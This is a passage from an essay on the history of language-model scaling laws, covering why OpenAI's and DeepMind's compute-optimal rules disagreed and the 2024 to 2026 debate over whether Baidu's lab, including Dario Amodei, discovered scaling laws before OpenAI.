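Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the learning rate. Developers usually lower it gradually during a run, and the loss improves as the rate approaches zero. OpenAI scheduled its runs for about 130 billion tokens and treated losses recorded partway through as the results of shorter runs. But after 13 billion tokens on such a schedule, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than if the run had been planned to end there. The distortion is greatest for the short runs used with small compute budgets, and it makes the best model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does.

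Kaplan and colleagues had tested different learning rate schedules and concluded that the choice mostly didn't matter, provided the learning rate ended near zero. But the learning rate was not near zero when they took their intermediate readings. They also noted as a caveat that they had not tried higher learning rates for short runs.

The explanation was plausible, but later experiments pointed elsewhere. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's rule on two collections of web text and then removed the causes of the discrepancy one by one. They found three:

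- OpenAI left out the cost of a model's last layer, which turns its internal calculations into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. In a small model this layer can account for most of the arithmetic.
- OpenAI raised the learning rate gradually over the first 3,000 steps of every run, or about 1.6 billion tokens. By DeepMind's rule, a model with 10 million parameters needs only about 200 million tokens in total, so its ideal run would be over long before this warm-up finished.
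- OpenAI did not adjust the optimizer's settings to the size of the model.

Once all three problems were corrected, the results agreed closely with DeepMind's. Even a constant learning rate gave the same rule, so lowering the rate carefully was not essential. Baidu's researchers had largely avoided the third problem in 2017 because they usually searched for a new learning rate and batch size at each amount of data.

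According to *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?*, Pearce and Song, also in 2024, focused on how OpenAI counted parameters. Kaplan and colleagues had excluded the tables that translate between tokens and the model's internal numbers, because this made the trend cleaner. One of their small models, with two layers, had about 400,000 parameters by this count, but its vocabulary table held another 6.4 million. For their model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, the table added only about 5 percent. The larger model was 3,750 times the size of the smaller one by OpenAI's count and about 230 times by a full count. Excluding the tables therefore distorts a slope fitted mostly to small models. Wallstreetcn reports that Weng's June 2026 review discusses parameter counting as the mainstream explanation.

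In July 2026, Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimizing language models at OpenAI, published a blog post arguing that the original scaling law was wrong because of a bug. Sander Dieleman, a researcher at DeepMind, shared the post and commented that the error had probably caused the industry to waste a lot of compute on oversized, undertrained models. In its article, Wallstreetcn accuses OpenAI of misleading the whole field and attributes the error to the fixed 130 billion tokens and the falling learning rate. DeepMind had given the same explanation in milder language in 2022, and Porian and colleagues had since found that it was not the main cause. Almeida was less accusatory than Wallstreetcn. He admitted that he had missed the problem too, and asked OpenAI's researchers to add a corrective note to their paper.

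By then, developers had moved away from both rules. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, about 1,900 per parameter, compared with 20 for Chinchilla. DeepMind's rule minimizes only the cost of training. A company that expects to answer hundreds of millions of requests a day can save money overall by training a smaller model for longer, because each answer then costs less.

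## The claim that Baidu was first, 2024 to 2026

Most accounts of scaling laws begin with OpenAI's 2020 paper. The case for Baidu combines three claims: that Dario Amodei noticed the pattern while working there in 2014 and 2015, that Baidu's researchers published it first in 2017, and that OpenAI took it from them. The evidence supports Amodei's recollection and, with qualifications, Baidu's priority. It does not show that OpenAI took its results from Baidu, although several researchers moved from Baidu to OpenAI.

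### How the claim spread

Greg Diamos, who wrote the 2017 paper with eight others, made the case that Baidu was first on a Nutanix podcast, *Creating AI to Give People Superpowers*, in March 2024. He said the work began with Jesse Engel, a materials scientist at the lab, who was testing different settings of the speech recognition system. One of Engel's plots showed accuracy improving in a simple, regular way with the amount of data and the size of the model.

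Diamos later inherited a group of about 40 researchers and asked them to find out whether the effect was real. They spent about a year trying to disprove it with image recognition, other speech models and language models, but could not. He called the result "a repeatable recipe for intelligence". He also said that Amodei, another researcher in the group, "really got it" and later applied the idea to GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model.

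The wider debate followed an interview with Amodei on the Lex Fridman Podcast that November (*Transcript for Dario Amodei*). Asked about the history of scaling, he started with the speech recognition systems he had worked on under Andrew Ng at Baidu. As a newcomer, he had wondered what would happen if the networks had more layers and more data, and he found that the models kept improving as he made them larger and trained them for longer on more data. He said that he "didn't measure things precisely in those days" and that he and his colleagues had only an "informal sense" of the pattern.

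Later that month, Booth (2024) credited Baidu for a different reason. He wrote in the TIME article *Is AI Progress Slowing Down* that Baidu's researchers had shown in 2017 that more data and computing power produced mathematically predictable improvements, and that OpenAI noticed the same trend in 2020 and coined the term "scaling laws". He also quoted the podcast, but only on whether progress would continue.

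Sensi Tech Hub's *Did China's Baidu discover scaling laws before OpenAI?*, a repost of a South China Morning Post article, describes a revived online debate over whether Baidu laid the groundwork for large AI models before OpenAI. Some participants argued that China had begun exploring these ideas before the United States. The article cites Amodei's memories of 2014 in support.

Chinese publications wrote about the story again in 2026, when Amodei was well known in China for Anthropic's refusal to serve Chinese users. In its November profile in 虎嗅网, the investment news service PEdaily calls him Baidu's fiercest former employee and finds it ironic that his first job outside academia was at a Chinese company. It also reports that commenters jokingly ask what that year at Baidu did to him. When a Bloomberg host asked Amodei whether his time at Baidu had influenced his later position, he said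 it hadn't really. In context, the question was about his attitude to China, not scaling.

A second article in 虎嗅网, published on December 3, advises readers not to let their dislike of Amodei cloud their judgment of him. It presents him as the industry's most consistent believer in scaling laws, starting with his work at Baidu. Other Chinese writers still start the history of scaling laws with OpenAI. The July 2026 article in Wallstreetcn about the bug in OpenAI's work treats the 2020 formula as the original scaling law.

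Baidu's leaders are mostly absent from these accounts. The PEdaily profile quotes the company's founder, Robin Li, speaking at Baidu's annual conference a week before Anthropic's listing, but he was talking about businesses whose AI bills rise while their profits don't.

### What Amodei noticed

Amodei's recollection fits what Baidu published at the time. *Deep Speech 2*, published in December 2015, reported gains from both more data and larger networks. Amodei is listed first among its 34 authors because the list is alphabetical. The paper documents the pattern, but the evidence for how much importance he attached to it at the time comes mostly from memory.

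Amodei was not alone in noticing it. Diamos credits Engel with the first plot, and Amodei said on the podcast that he had formed his impression "along with colleagues".

Later accounts make the observation more precise than he did. The PEdaily profile describes model, data and computing power growing together, but *Deep Speech 2* does not describe this joint growth. Diamos remembers Engel's plot as involving both data and model size, though he was speaking about nine years later. The lab may therefore have had a joint result that it never published in that form.

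According to PEdaily, Amodei also compared the experiments at Baidu to a chemical reaction, but on the podcast he used the comparison for scaling in general. In his comparison, network size, training time and data are the ingredients, and if a developer adds more of only one, the others run out and the reaction stops. The December article in 虎嗅网 says the improvements at Baidu were as predictable as a physical law, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that he did not measure them precisely.

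In Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei put it slightly more strongly, saying that the speech work had a big impact on him "because I saw these very smooth trends". But he said on the podcast that he first thought the pattern might be a quirk of speech recognition.

### Who published first

The PEdaily profile covers *Deep Speech 2* and OpenAI's 2020 paper but omits Baidu's 2017 paper, which is much better evidence that Baidu was first than Amodei's memories are. Hestness and colleagues published their results on December 1, 2017, more than two years before OpenAI's paper, and their experiments included language models.

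The strength of the case for Baidu depends on how narrowly one defines the discovery. Hestness's guest biography, on TWIML's *Joel Hestness*, describes his work at Baidu as the first to demonstrate predictable scaling laws "for modern deep learning algorithms". The word "modern" excludes the earlier work at Bell Labs and Microsoft, but *Deep Speech 2* had already reported a power law for a modern network. The 2017 work was new in showing the same regularity in several fields at once, with a search for the best model size at each amount of data.

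The biography also credits the Baidu work with starting a trend of scaling studies. Rosenfeld's group acknowledged that the Baidu paper was closely related to theirs, but DeepMind's Chinchilla paper does not cite it, so the Baidu paper's influence was uneven.

Booth's summary in TIME gives Baidu too much credit on one point, because Baidu's researchers did not measure how error changes with computing power, the relationship a company most needs when deciding how many chips to buy. OpenAI's paper made the term "scaling laws" standard in AI but did not coin it, since physicists had used it for decades.

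Some researchers now credit both labs. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) credits Baidu's paper, "and soon after" OpenAI's, with founding the field by showing that loss follows power laws in data, parameters and compute. The two papers together do show this, but Baidu's has only the law for data.

Amodei called the early 2020 paper the one "that first showed it", and then said that it was "where we first showed it for language". If he meant that nobody had done so before, he was wrong about scaling with data, which Baidu had already shown with its word and character models. But he may have meant only that it was his team's first paper on the subject, since he went on to describe the team's later work on images, video and mathematics.

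### From Baidu to OpenAI

Diamos is the most direct witness for the claim that OpenAI's work came from Baidu, but his chronology is unreliable. He dated the 2017 paper to 2016, and he seems to place Amodei at Baidu when the group understood its results. According to PEdaily, Amodei left Baidu at the end of 2015. If the year of experiments Diamos describes led up to the paper's publication, it began after Amodei left. Amodei could have taken the lessons of the speech work with him, but not the 2017 results, and he did not co-author the paper.

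He spent about ten months at Google and joined OpenAI in 2016. Two other researchers from Baidu's lab joined OpenAI. Rewon Child had worked on speech recognition at Baidu, and at OpenAI he helped write the efficient Transformer code used for its January 2020 paper. Heewoo Jun is a stronger link, because he and eight others wrote Baidu's 2017 paper. He didn't co-write the January 2020 paper, but he did co-write its sequel later that year, which found similar laws for images, video and mathematics.

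Jack Clark's newsletter and OpenAI's citation show that OpenAI's researchers knew of Baidu's results by the time they published, but not that those results prompted OpenAI's project.

Kaplan and colleagues include a note on who did what. Jared Kaplan, a theoretical physicist, and Sam McCandlish led the research, while Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". His role could have been important, since a senior researcher who already believed in scaling would have been inclined to support a project to measure it. But the note does not support the idea that Amodei brought a finished discovery from Baidu and published it under another company's name.

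Amodei gives Baidu a smaller part when he explains what convinced him. On the Lex Fridman podcast, he said that things clicked when he saw the results of GPT-1, the first model in OpenAI's GPT series, because developers could train such a model on trillions of words. He dated this to 2017, but OpenAI did not release GPT-1 until 2018, so he may have seen early results or misremembered the year. When asked in a16z's *Improving AI* interview what had made him so confident that scaling laws would hold, he named GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

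He also said others had reached similar views around the same time, including Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who "might've been the first one", and Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He did not mention the 2017 Baidu paper in this history. This is surprising, because the paper addressed the doubt he remembers having at Baidu about whether the pattern was specific to speech.

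The December article in 虎嗅网 describes "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", a document that Amodei wrote at OpenAI in 2017. It listed what he thought mattered for progress: the amount of computing power, the quantity, quality and variety of data, the length of training, an objective that still works at larger scale, and methods that keep the calculations stable. He thought that most other clever ideas in the design of AI systems hardly mattered. Several items on the list match what he remembers varying at Baidu, which suggests that the experience shaped his thinking. But the list is qualitative and gives no formula for how quickly error falls.

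OpenAI's paper also contained much that Baidu's did not, so any influence most likely came through an intuition Amodei acquired while working on speech. OpenAI later gave him the means to act on it. Big Technology reports that OpenAI assigned 50 to 60 percent of its computing power to GPT-3, which he led.

### An American lab with a Chinese owner

Some people who argue online that Baidu was first give China the credit. Baidu, a Chinese company, paid for the research, but its California lab recruited much of its staff from American universities and technology companies. Diamos had a doctorate from Georgia Tech and had worked at the chipmaker Nvidia. Hestness had studied computer architecture at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, according to his speaker biography, O'Reilly's *Joel Hestness* (2018).

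The lab's location in California does not weaken Baidu's claim as a company, just as few people would deny Google credit for the Chinchilla paper because DeepMind is based in London. But it does make the 2017 paper weak evidence that research in China was ahead of research in the United States. Baidu's main speech recognition team, in Beijing, competed with the Californian lab and took a different approach.

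### Why Baidu did not build on it

*Anthropic创始人，到底在"百度"经历了什么？* (成, 2026), an article for the technology site Leiphone, gives the fullest account of this rivalry. It describes the conditions in which the lab worked but doesn't discuss scaling laws. The lab's researchers had an advanced speech system that beat those of Google, Microsoft and Apple on public tests, but they lacked recordings from real use and could not get high-quality data from Baidu's search business. The team in Beijing, led by Jia Lei, had that data and a less fashionable system that already worked in Baidu's products.

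In an internal test, Jia's team won by a small margin. Ng then reportedly complained to senior managers that the team's data had problems. Baidu put the speech team under Ng, and Jia left to co-found a robotics company. Even so, Ng's system did not replace the older one on a large scale. Ng left in March 2017, and a few months later Baidu merged the Silicon Valley lab into its self-driving and other divisions.

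Big Technology gives a shorter but similar account, blaming fights over control of the lab's technology and resources, followed by interference from powerful people in China and the departure of much of the staff. Ng declined to comment for that article.

These accounts rely heavily on participants' recollections, and they disagree about timing. Big Technology reports that the team fell apart around the time of the 2015 dinner that led to OpenAI's founding, while 成 reports that the lab was merged into other divisions two years later. The scaling research also continued after Ng left. The 2017 paper came out nine months after his departure, Ardalani and colleagues still gave the Silicon Valley AI Lab as their affiliation on a 2018 paper, and O'Reilly's conference program listed Hestness there that September. Office politics may explain why the lab lost people and influence, but they don't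 fully explain why Baidu never trained a very large language model based on its own scaling curves.

Cost and purpose probably mattered too. Diamos told Nutanix that language models at the time served mainly as a spell checker for speech recognition. Better spelling in voice searches was useful to Baidu, but it would hardly have justified the tens of millions of dollars that OpenAI spent on GPT-3. The lab's 2019 forecast of the chips and memory needed for larger language models was also discouraging.

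By the time GPT-3 came out, the Baidu researchers who had measured the scaling curves were moving to different companies. Diamos later co-founded Lamini, an AI software company. Hestness joined the American chipmaker Cerebras, where he continued to study scaling laws and used them to develop the Cerebras-GPT family of language models.
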